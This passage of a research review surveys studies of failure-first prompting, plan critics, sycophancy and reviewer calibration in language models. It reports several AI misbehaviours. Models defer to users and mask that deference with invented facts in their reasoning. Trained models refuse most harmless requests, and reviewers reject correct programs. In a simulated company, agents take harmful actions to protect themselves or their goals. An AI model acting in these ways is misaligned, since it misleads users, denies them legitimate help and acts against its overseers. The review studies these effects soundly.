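The reflector reads the plan along with this list, the available tools and a summary of what the agent has done so far. Its instructions allow it to pass the plan or report at most two critical errors, quoting evidence for each. If it reports any, it rewrites the plan, using the examples as a guide. The agent can also ask for a new plan when it gets stuck, and the reflector checks that one too.

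Wang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4.1 on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning.

| Version | Score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a reflector | 46.06% | 76 |
| Agent that criticises its work afterwards | 49.70% | 82 |
| PreFlect without the error list | 50.30% | 83 |
| PreFlect without re-planning | 51.52% | 85 |
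| Full PreFlect | 58.18% | 96 |

Without the list, the agent answered only one more question when it was criticised in advance than when it was criticised afterwards, a negligible difference. Anticipating failure seems to have helped mainly when the reflector knew how similar tasks had failed. It also helped much less when the agent could not change course later, presumably because many obstacles, such as a dead website, appear only once the work has started. Chance could account for part of these differences, since a score on 165 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points. But the full system also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.30% to 59.39%, using a list made from GPT-4.1's mistakes. For GPT-4.1, the system raised the cost of the whole test by only 18%.

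The reflector flagged 74% of the updated plans as risky, mostly for failing to check every condition. Wang and colleagues conclude that most plans contained critical errors. They may be right, since the agent without a reflector failed more than half the questions. But the 74% measures only how often the reflector flagged a plan. Finding out how many of those plans would have failed requires running them unrevised. The better scores suggest that flagging and revising plans did more good than harm overall.

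In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to give warnings. It learned from an agent's successful and failed runs in a particular environment, and it warns the agent only when it predicts that the next action will lead to failure. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 54.6% to 78.9% on simulated science experiments and from 72.7% to 80.4% on tasks involving websites.

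Knowledge of the environment probably accounts for much of this gain. On the science tasks, showing Claude a successful run of a similar task raised its success rate to 70.2%. Warnings from the model raised it to 71.4% after the model's first stage of training, and did clearly better than the example only after a further stage that rewarded the model when the agent succeeded. Still, warnings seem to be an efficient way to pass on this knowledge. In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues found that giving the agent only predictions of failure worked nearly as well as advising it at every step.

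### Listing harms before an answer

Listing harms can change single answers as well as plans. Kim and colleagues tested InvThink both as a prompt and as a training method, and the two sets of results are easy to mix up. With the prompt, the model lists the harms, consequences and constraints described earlier, then answers. Anyone can use the prompt without retraining a model.

The InvThink paper tested its prompt on three small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The most relevant benchmark is TRIDENT, a set of 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The average was 3.22 with no special prompt, 2.62 with explicit safety instructions and 2.19 with the InvThink prompt. The average was still 3.21 with a prompt that asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so longer thinking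 alone does not explain the improvement.

The prompt's other improvements were smaller. Accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose by one, three and nine percentage points. In a simulated company where an agent could take harmful actions to protect itself or its goals, the rate of such actions fell from 4–7% to 2–3%.

Training had a larger effect. After both stages, the three models averaged 1.57 for harmfulness on TRIDENT, compared with 1.89 for models that went through both stages without lists of harms. But another experiment casts doubt on whether the focus on failure was responsible. Kim and colleagues rewrote the harm lists in 23,063 training examples as lists of positive goals, then trained one copy of a model on each version. Both copies answered all the TRIDENT requests safely, but each also refused 98% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark for overcautious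 refusals.

Those copies had gone through only the first stage of training, and a model that is only given the prompt may behave quite differently. The experiment does show a limit of harmfulness scores. All the requests in TRIDENT are harmful, so a model can score well by refusing them. If the office manager asks whether to open a café, a refusal would do no harm, but it wouldn't help the manager decide. None of these benchmarks measures whether advice leads to a better decision.

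Kim and colleagues also varied how many lines of reasoning about harm the prompt asked for, from one to eleven. The second-largest Qwen model was safest with two to five and slightly less safe with more, while the largest was safest with five to nine. This gives some support for limiting the length of a list of faults, though the experiment again measured safety.

### A test that found no reliable gain

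The most sceptical evidence comes from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026), which gave models 50 planning tasks in ordinary English, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels or assigning patients to hospital beds. Each task had a formal description that let a program check every action and decide whether the plan reached its goal. Forty of the tasks had a solution.

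Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested six ways of prompting on four models. The one closest to a failure-first prompt asked the model to list six to twelve constraints before planning. It raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini from 12.5% to 20% and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 45% to 57.5%, but it made no difference to GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did slightly worse. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did best, averaging 47.5% across the four models, compared with 35% for a direct request. Some differences will look significant by chance when there are many comparisons, and after the researchers corrected for this, no method was reliably better than the direct request.

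Some methods also cost more because they used more tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. Listing constraints used roughly twice as many tokens as a direct request, and repeated self-critique used about five times as many. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes and scores many partial plans, used 22 times as many and lowered the success rate of three models. The paper's conclusion gives the extra cost of the most expensive methods as "up to 20 to 30 times".

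The instructions in this test allowed the self-critic to report only wrong names, wrongly ordered details and formatting errors, because earlier research had found models unreliable at judging the substance of their own plans. It could not object, for example, that a plan put a patient in a dirty bed. Its failure to help is therefore weak evidence about whether a critic that looks for faults in a plan's substance would help.

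A separate trial did allow such objections. The model acted one step at a time, a critic reviewed each action before it was taken, and an impossible action ended the attempt. None of the four models did better with the critic. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. Another 15% ran out of turns, up from 0.6%, because each rejected action used up a turn. The critic was the same model reading the same history, and it could not look up the current state of the task.

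### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly for statistical reasons. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had 40 solvable tasks, so a method had to raise success by at least 25 percentage points to count as reliably better. They accept that some of the gains they saw may be real. PreFlect's 12-point gain on GAIA would have been well below their threshold, so their test is better evidence against large improvements than against smaller, useful ones.

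The scoring differs too. In SIMMER, a plan that goes from three failures to one counts as an improvement. In the formal test, a single impossible action makes the whole plan fail, so a critic that finds two of three faults gets no credit.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models that had no special training in reasoning, because the prompting methods were designed for such models. In the kitchen tasks, critique helped the two strongest models most, so we might expect GPT-4o-mini to gain little. But the lack of reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model either, and it gained from PreFlect.

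The critic's knowledge of what to look for probably matters more. Lu and colleagues named the hazards. PreFlect had a list of past errors and lost about two thirds of its gain without it. The formal test gave its models the rules of each task, but not the usual ways that plans for such tasks fail. InvThink's prompt is an exception because it worked without naming a particular harm, but the danger in an openly unethical request is not hard to spot. How well a bare instruction to list failures works may depend on whether the model already knows which failures are likely.

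### From kitchens to life and business advice

In SIMMER, agents that received feedback after every action made almost no impossible moves, but they had more latent failures than the plain prompt produced, 1.98 per plan against 1.11. A latent failure, such as slicing chicken on the wrong board, looks like a success when it happens, so nothing warned the agents along the way. Signing a lease for a café can go wrong in the same way. The landlord accepts, the builders finish the shop and the café opens. When trouble shows months later, the owner cannot undo the lease. Someone who plans to open the café and adjust as problems arise has the same weakness as those agents, which is a good reason to look for irreversible steps beforehand.

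Planning in a kitchen is much easier in other respects, because the model has a complete list of objects and rules, and raw chicken always contaminates the board. An assistant advising the office manager does not know how many people walk past the shop or how the landlord would respond to a request for an earlier exit. More careful checking can reveal that these facts are missing, but it cannot supply them. Web research is closer to her situation, because the agent has to find information and may discover that a source no longer exists. It still differs from a question like "should I quit my job?" because every GAIA question has a correct answer that someone can check.

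The results suggest that giving the assistant a list of common ways cafés fail would help her more than asking it to be a harsh critic. She could compile the list by asking former owners or using records of local closures. It would still be weaker than PreFlect's, because Wang and colleagues could run the same task three times and compare the successes with the failures, which she can't do with her café. A former owner may, for example, blame the rent even though a neighbour who paid the same rent did well.

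The office manager most needs to know whether to open a café at all, and SIMMER did not test that kind of decision. Every plan had to end with serving the dish, and no check allowed the model to conclude that it should not cook. Only the formal test included anything similar, with ten tasks that had no solution. Its prompts told models that they could declare a task unsolvable, but they did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at these tasks. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. When asked to list constraints first, models correctly declared a task unsolvable in five of 40 attempts, compared with two for the direct request. These were older models, and an impossible puzzle is not the same as an unwise business. But they usually produced a plan when no plan would work, and neither SIMMER nor the web research tested whether newer models do the same.

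## Whether asking for objections reduces sycophancy

The simulated kitchen and the planning puzzles could not measure sycophancy because they involved no user who was attached to a plan. Measuring it requires a user with an opinion and a way to find out what the model would have said without that opinion.

### Telling agreement from deference

Praise for the office manager's café could be deference or a fair judgement. To tell which, researchers ask the same question several times and change only what the user appears to believe.

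If the question has a known answer, they can ask it with and without the user's opinion. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, first alone and then with a correct or an incorrect opinion attached. They separate two kinds of change that many earlier studies had combined:

sycophancy rate = correct answers that a wrong opinion turned wrong ÷ all answers that were correct without an opinion

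correction rate = wrong answers that a correct opinion put right ÷ all answers that were wrong without an opinion

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on its own. When users state wrong opinions, it abandons 21 of those 70 correct answers, so its sycophancy rate is 30%. When users state correct opinions, it fixes 18 of its 30 wrong answers, so its correction rate is 60%. A model that ignored its users completely would score zero on both, which is the best possible sycophancy rate but the worst possible correction rate.

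All 14 models followed users' opinions to some degree. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often but were not consistently better at correcting their own mistakes. The wording "we think the answer is" reduced accuracy the most, by 29 percentage points when the opinion was wrong.

Questions of taste or judgement have no answer key, so researchers test for sycophancy by giving the model opposite opinions. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time with users who said books are better than movies. It usually disagreed with users who preferred movies, so it seems to have had a stable preference. But it agreed both that cats are better than dogs and, in other conversations, that dogs are better than cats. The office manager could run the same test by giving her figures to an assistant twice, once as an enthusiast and once as a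 doubter. If the recommendation changes to match her attitude, she has learned little about the café.

### A plain instruction and a five-step exercise

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn this test into a score. They add a remark such as "It is certainly the case" to a contested yes-or-no question, then replace it with the opposite remark. If p₊ is the share of questions the model answers "yes" when the user leans towards yes, and p₋ is the share when the user leans towards no, the score is:

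S = log₁₀((p₊ + τ) / (p₋ + τ))

The constant τ is one millionth and only prevents division by zero. A score of zero means the remark makes no overall difference. A model that says yes to 80% of questions after one remark and 20% after the other scores 0.6, because 80 is four times 20. A negative score means the model tends to contradict the user.

They compared two remedies on 500 debate questions, using six models. One was a plain instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. The other was an exercise with ten worked examples and five steps:

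1. Identify what the user's remark suggests.
2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Say what the answer would be if the user's assumption were ignored.
5. Weigh both possibilities and answer.

The plain instruction was unreliable. It lowered the sycophancy scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not to zero, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. It also helped least when the user sounded certain, which was when the models were most sycophantic.

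The exercise worked much better. Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07 when the user sounded fairly confident, and Opus's fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain. A score of 1.40 corresponds to saying yes about 25 times as often when the user leans toward yes. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, still scored 0.37 when the user sounded certain.

Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict users on these questions, and the exercise made it do so more. Its score reached −0.374 when the user sounded certain, which means it said yes about 2.4 times as often to users who leaned towards no as to users who leaned towards yes. Bhalla and Gligorić report that the plain instruction also made Haiku more contrarian. A contrarian assistant still bases its answer on the user's opinion, so the office manager could get its approval by pretending to dislike the café.

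The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step 2 on the improvement. The plain instruction made the model answer in a single word, while the exercise gave it examples and space to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a bare challenge can make a model abandon correct answers or fix wrong ones, depending on how much it may write before answering. The plain instruction might have done better if it had given the model the same space.

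The exercise also has the model consider the opposite of whatever the user suggested, whereas a failure-first prompt always has it make the case against the plan. If the owner is enthusiastic, the two have much the same effect. But if the office manager is timid and already half expects to fail, a failure-first prompt pushes the model further toward her pessimistic view.

### Turning statements into questions

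Users can also avoid giving the model an opinion to defer to. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute took 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine and rewrote each one as ten statements. The statements based on "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" included a plain assertion, a belief and a conviction.

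GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to statements scored higher by 24% of the scale, and they scored higher still when the user sounded more certain.

Dubois and colleagues then tried having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. In a stricter version, a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model never saw the original statement. They compared both with an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic". Their estimates imply that the plain instruction cut the odds of a reply scoring above any given level of sycophancy by about 46%. Having the same model reword the statement cut them by about 62%, and having a separate model reword it cut them by about 81%.

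This is good evidence that rewording reduces measured sycophancy more than a plain instruction does, but the measure somewhat favours rewording, because a grader looking for excessive agreement will find less of it when the user has expressed no view. The median score was only 1 out of 15, so most replies had little sycophancy to remove. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not test whether the less sycophantic replies were more accurate.

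The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. This takes little effort and should help the office manager if she has been writing "I'm convinced this café will work". It would not help the owner who asked for a marketing plan for a second café, because that request can already be phrased as a question and still rest on the doubtful assumption that a second café is a good idea.

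### Why a wrong objection can help

An older experiment came closer to adding an objection. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on trivia questions accompanied by a user's incorrect belief, then added one dissenting answer that was also incorrect.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, user's belief only | Sycophantic answers, with a dissenter | Correct answers, user's belief only | Correct answers, with a dissenter |
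|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama-3-8B | 63.2% | 41.4% | 36.8% | 57.8% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 25.2% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 87.6% |

Nearly all the answers that stopped being sycophantic became correct, both in the base model, which had no assistant training, and in the instruction-tuned version. The dissenter had not supplied the correct answer, so the models must have drawn on what they had already learned. The disagreement seems to have weakened the influence of the user's belief enough for the models to use that knowledge.

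Zhu and colleagues took the idea from research on human groups. In their main experiments, models saw several other participants' answers. Llama-3 moved away from correct answers when the participants all gave the same wrong answer, but the same number of participants giving assorted wrong answers did little harm. This fits the view that much of the harm comes from agreement that nobody opposes.

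The result is encouraging for failure-first prompts, because even a poor list of faults might make an assistant less deferential by putting something other than the owner's enthusiasm into the context window. But if a poor list can do this, a drop in sycophancy doesn't show whether the faults are real. The trivia models also had correct answers to fall back on, whereas no model has learned whether this particular café will succeed. Weakening the owner's influence may therefore just give more influence to the objections.

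### What else the instruction suppresses

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tests whether these effects depend on exact wording. The researchers gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions, including one that asked for reassurance and one that asked for independent judgement. In a check on part of the data, the request for independent judgement lowered agreement with statements that rested on doubtful assumptions by 19.6 percentage points, and two paraphrases of it lowered agreement by 18.2 points on average. On forum posts whose authors other readers had judged to be in the wrong, the original request reduced the share of replies siding with the author by only 4.2 points, and the paraphrases by 2.9.

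The effect therefore had the same direction after rewording, but its size depended heavily on the task. Both sets of material count every agreement as sycophantic. A model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score, so these results can't show whether the instruction improved the models' judgement or just made them disagree more.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) describe deference to users as part of a broader habit of revising answers in response to whatever is in the context window. They gave models suggested answers from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the suggestions would have made a correct answer wrong, and half would have corrected a wrong one.

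Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% vs. 78% of the time), but it also adopted fewer of the trustworthy sources' suggestions (27% vs. 98%). Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect within a single model. They mentioned only the user but also made the models less likely to follow the sources. Across the four frontier models, the drop in following the user and the drop in following the sources had a correlation of 0.87. Some of the second drop was beneficial, since half of the suggestions were wrong, but a person who uploads a reliable market report would not want the assistant to ignore it.

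An instruction against sycophancy can make some models less certain of correct answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that such an instruction often reduced errors that matched the user's belief, by up to 6.5 percentage points. With reasoning turned off, it also replaced about a fifth of DeepSeek's and Doubao's correct answers with uncertain ones.

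Training, like prompting, can make a model resist valid corrections as well as baseless objections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers when users objected without giving a reason. On one set of fact-checking questions, the model gave way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct wrong answers when shown evidence supporting the correction. Training it both to keep correct answers and to accept supported corrections reduced this trade-off, though not on every set of questions. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of the correct answers that users offered after a mistake.

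Buchan found a milder version of this using steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

The five-step exercise may avoid some of this damage. When Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, it still responded to the evidence and largely ignored how certain the user sounded. They ran this check on only one model, so it is unclear whether the others, especially Haiku, would do the same.

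### Reasoning can hide deference

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking for written reasoning is enough to remedy sycophancy. Their paper, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, presented in July at the ACL conference on language research, covers six models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts suggested an answer, presented as either the user's own view or a Stanford professor's.

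Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When the professor backed a wrong answer, Qwen-2.5-7B abandoned 84% of its correct answers without reasoning and 21% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception on factual questions, abandoning 8% of its correct answers for the user's suggestion without reasoning and 17% with it. These are old models, but the Claude result shows that extra reasoning can also make a model more likely to give the answer the user wants.

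When a model gave in to a suggested answer after reasoning, its text could make that answer look well supported. On factual questions, the most common sign was a conclusion that switched to the suggested answer after the reasoning had pointed to a different one or to none. Less often, the model invented facts or made calculation errors. On questions of judgement, it mainly praised the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks. The length and tone of the reasoning were of little help in telling whether the model had given in.

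A failure-first prompt directly counters one-sidedness by making the model write down drawbacks. Inconsistency is harder to prevent, because the model can list serious faults and still tell the office manager to go ahead.

### When the user wants criticism

A person who asks for objections has told the model what would please them. A model that would otherwise have praised their plan to please them could now list faults for the same reason, and its reply would look independent without being so. The results from Huang and colleagues give this worry some support. On the statements with doubtful assumptions, asking for reassurance raised agreement by 22.4 percentage points, and asking for independent judgement lowered it by almost as much. Models that gave users what they asked for would produce much the same pattern. The results on the forum posts fit this explanation less well, because asking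 for reassurance changed the verdicts far more than asking for independence did.

One reply is that why the model made a criticism matters little if the criticism is sound. The office manager can recalculate her 144 customers a day, and the figure is correct whatever led the assistant to produce it. A request for faults also doesn't specify which faults the plan has, so the model may have to examine the plan to give an answer she likes. This defence is much stronger for the list of faults than for the recommendation, because she can check each fault separately, while a harsh recommendation may come partly from the request to be harsh.

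Shapira and colleagues argue instead that seeking approval may not explain much of models' sycophancy. They told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would see it and would score it only on factual correctness. A user's wrong belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models seemed to treat the belief as information about the question.

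That weakens the original objection but raises another. If models treat unsupported statements as evidence, they may also give some weight to "this plan has failed" when they later judge the plan, an effect similar to explanation bias in people. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether this happens with advice.

Telling a model to assume that a plan failed may bias its advice against the plan. A user can check for this by starting a new conversation, telling the model that the plan succeeded, and asking it to explain the success before it gives a recommendation. If the advice changes from "don't sign" to "go ahead", the assumed outcome probably determined the advice. Facts that matter in both versions, such as the number of customers needed to break even, deserve more attention than either recommendation.

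None of these studies tests the failure-first prompt on open-ended advice. Huang and colleagues came closest, because their material included ELEPHANT's requests for advice. Two of their eight wordings were meant to counter the user's framing or encourage independent judgement, but neither had the model list failure modes before recommending anything. The models answered in one to three sentences, and their replies remained largely sycophantic under most of the wordings. A direct test would need sound and flawed versions of the same plans, each presented by both an enthusiastic and a doubtful owner. To succeed, the prompt would have to make the advice depend less on the owner's attitude while keeping it sensitive to the plan's flaws.

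## More doubt, false alarms and real detection

A failure-first prompt helps the office manager only if it makes the assistant doubt bad plans more than good ones. If the assistant becomes equally doubtful about every plan, it may sound more careful and even give more realistic odds, but she still can't tell which plans to drop. Researchers measure how realistic the odds are separately from how well they distinguish good plans from bad ones, because a prompt can improve one without changing the other.

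### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. When a well-calibrated model gives each of many plans a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them succeed. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which puts similar estimates into groups and compares each group's average estimate with its success rate:

calibration error = (size of group ÷ number of estimates) × |average estimate − success rate|, summed over all groups

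Discrimination is how well the estimates separate good plans from bad ones, regardless of how high the estimates are on average. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good plan has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC requires no assumptions about how the estimates are distributed (*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, 2026).

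Suppose a model estimates the chance of success for ten plans, four of which succeed, and a new prompt then lowers every estimate by 40 percentage points.

| Plans | Number that succeed | Original estimate | Estimate with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 3 | 90% | 50% |
| Other five | 1 | 70% | 30% |

The original estimates were 30 points too high for the first group and 50 points too high for the second, so the calibration error was 0.40. The new prompt lowers every estimate by 40 points, which leaves both groups off by only 10 points and cuts the error to 0.10. But the AUROC stays the same, because the order of the estimates doesn't change. There are 24 ways to pair a plan that succeeds with one that fails. The successful plan has the higher estimate in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and has the lower estimate in two. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71,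 with either prompt.

Lower estimates can still change decisions. Someone who accepts any plan rated above 60% would have accepted all ten before and would now accept none. With the original estimates, they could have picked out the better five by accepting only plans rated above 80%. A model that rated every plan at 40% would have a calibration error of zero, but its estimates would be useless for choosing between plans.

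### Telling a reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether looking for faults improves calibration, discrimination or both. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. A second instance of the same model then reviewed each patch (proposed code change). The reviewer could read the files and their history but not run tests.

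The ordinary prompt told the reviewer to estimate the probability that the patch was correct. The adversarial prompt told it that its job was to find problems, and to look for bugs and report them before giving an estimate. The adversarial prompt is very close to a failure-first prompt, and it makes the reviewer a red-team agent as this report uses the term.

Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of being correct, while adversarial reviewers did so for 45%. Confident approval of bad work fell sharply, but the results for each model show that the drop did not always come from better detection.

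| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Calibration error, ordinary → adversarial | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary → adversarial | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Fall in estimate for working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
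| Fall in estimate for failing patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

GPT's estimates fell almost equally for good and bad patches, much like the estimates for the ten invented plans. This improved its calibration, because it had been far too optimistic, but GPT got no better at telling good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues got a better result without any criticism by using Platt scaling, which adjusts estimates using a curve fitted to past estimates and their outcomes. This reduced the error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for adversarial review.

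Platt scaling needs cases with known outcomes. A software team can collect these, but the office manager has no record of a hundred similar cafés. A prompt might be the only correction available to her, and she would not know how much pessimism to ask for. If most of the patches had worked, lowering every estimate could have made calibration worse.

Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, as a useful critic's should. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini), and Gemini had only 22 working patches to compare. Even with Claude's AUROC of 0.64, the reviewer would give the bad patch a higher estimate than the good one in about 36% of pairs, counting each tie as half.

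A patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, shows how the adversarial prompt can help. The patch added one line to make the site fetch a new identifier for each book. An ordinary reviewer found this plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The adversarial reviewer followed the identifier through the code, noticed that a later function would leave it out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. In the example that opens the paper, however, the adversarial reviewer mentioned minor concerns but still gave a failing patch an 85% chance.

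Adversarial review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review. It also took an average of 23.4 steps instead of 12.7, so some of the benefit may have come from searching for longer. The extra 29 cents is negligible for a software team if the reviews are better, but a curve could have improved GPT's results more cheaply.

The models also shared fewer wrong predictions with the adversarial prompt. When they estimated their chances before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With adversarial review of finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. The two conditions differ in both the prompt and the timing of the estimate, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of criticism. Lower estimates alone would also break up some agreement, and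 shared predictions of failure would often be right because most patches failed.

Two other results from Kaddour and colleagues show that an agent can become more doubtful without getting better at telling success from failure. They asked agents for confidence estimates during their work, and Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, a drop they call "cold feet". Its confidence fell by 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 points on tasks that failed, so larger drops were, if anything, slightly associated with success.

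They also combined the estimate made before a task with the one made after it. For GPT, keeping the lower of the two reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 but left the AUROC at about the level of ordinary review. Keeping the higher one gave a calibration error of 0.44 and the best AUROC of any method, 0.68. The pattern was the same for Claude. These AUROC figures are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks, but they don't support the idea that the more pessimistic estimate is better at distinguishing successes from failures.

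### Seeing the difference and drawing the line

Many reviews end in a yes or a no instead of a probability. For these, researchers use signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity from its criterion. Sensitivity is how different good and bad work look to the reviewer, and the criterion is where it draws the line between accepting and rejecting. Psychologists write sensitivity as d′:

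d′ = z(share of bad work rejected) − z(share of good work rejected)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer that rejects 84% of bad work and 50% of good work has a d′ of about 1. So does one that rejects 50% of bad work and 16% of good work. The first reviewer is stricter, but both are equally good at telling bad work from good.

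*Represented but misread* (2026) tested manipulations meant to shift models towards one answer or the other. In the 14 comparisons where the models still had room to change, the criterion moved reliably every time, but sensitivity moved reliably in only three. An instruction to act as a harsh sceptic could easily work the same way.

Even the text that accompanies a piece of work can shift a reviewer's criterion for calling it wrong. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one requirement, and the models always saw the customer review that revealed the problem. Chen and colleagues varied only the account of how the assistant had checked its work, from no account to eight detailed steps.

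The five reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors however detailed the account was, and they named the right problem in 98% of those cases. But more detail made some of them reject more correct recommendations. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed, and the three open-weight models accounted for most of the effect. A test with only bad recommendations would not have revealed this problem, because all five reviewers would have scored nearly perfectly.

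When the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, this was the stated reason for rejection in about 60% of the false alarms. Adding the names removed that complaint and greatly reduced false alarms, though some remained. A critic may therefore object because it can't match the evidence to the plan. If the office manager gives an assistant rents and customer counts for several sites, she should label each figure with its site before taking the assistant's doubts seriously.

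### Rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured what happens when a prompt asks a reviewer for more than a verdict. They gave five models short programs with descriptions of what each should do. Every task had a correct version and a buggy one, and the models had to judge them without running them. The simplest prompt asked for a yes or no, a longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked the model to explain and fix any fault. The choice of prompt greatly changed GPT-4o's results.

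| Prompt | Correct programs rejected: HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| With an explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% | 45.0% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 87.9% | 60.0% |

The column headings are three standard collections of programming tasks. On MBPP, the longest prompt raised the number of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected from 184 to 451 and cut the number of buggy programs it approved from 19 to almost none. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each additional buggy program it caught.

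All five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the simplest, but the increase was not equally reliable across models. When Jin and Chen ran the longest prompt again for a later experiment, GPT-4o's rejection rate on HumanEval was similar, at 70.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell from 34.1% to 25.0%, no higher than with the simplest prompt. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects on Claude and Gemini and made Mistral Small less strict.

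Of the 4,190 explanations for these false alarms, 48% cited a supposed mistake in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would expose it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the description, 13% cited a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as counting one item too few, and 12% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style were rare. In the café plan, adding a requirement would mean rejecting a site because it has no parking, although the office manager never said she needed any.

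The longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have caused GPT-4o to reject a program. The request for a fix must have affected the verdict in some other way, perhaps by suggesting that there was something to fix. GPT-4o also sometimes rejected a program and then explained why the program was correct. Running the programs would expose many of these mistakes.

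### Giving reasons before the verdict

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly tested the effect of giving reasons before or after the verdict. The benchmark has 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. One design in each pair passes its tests and the other fails, usually because of a real mistake made by a language model. Reviewers saw one design at a time and could not simulate it.

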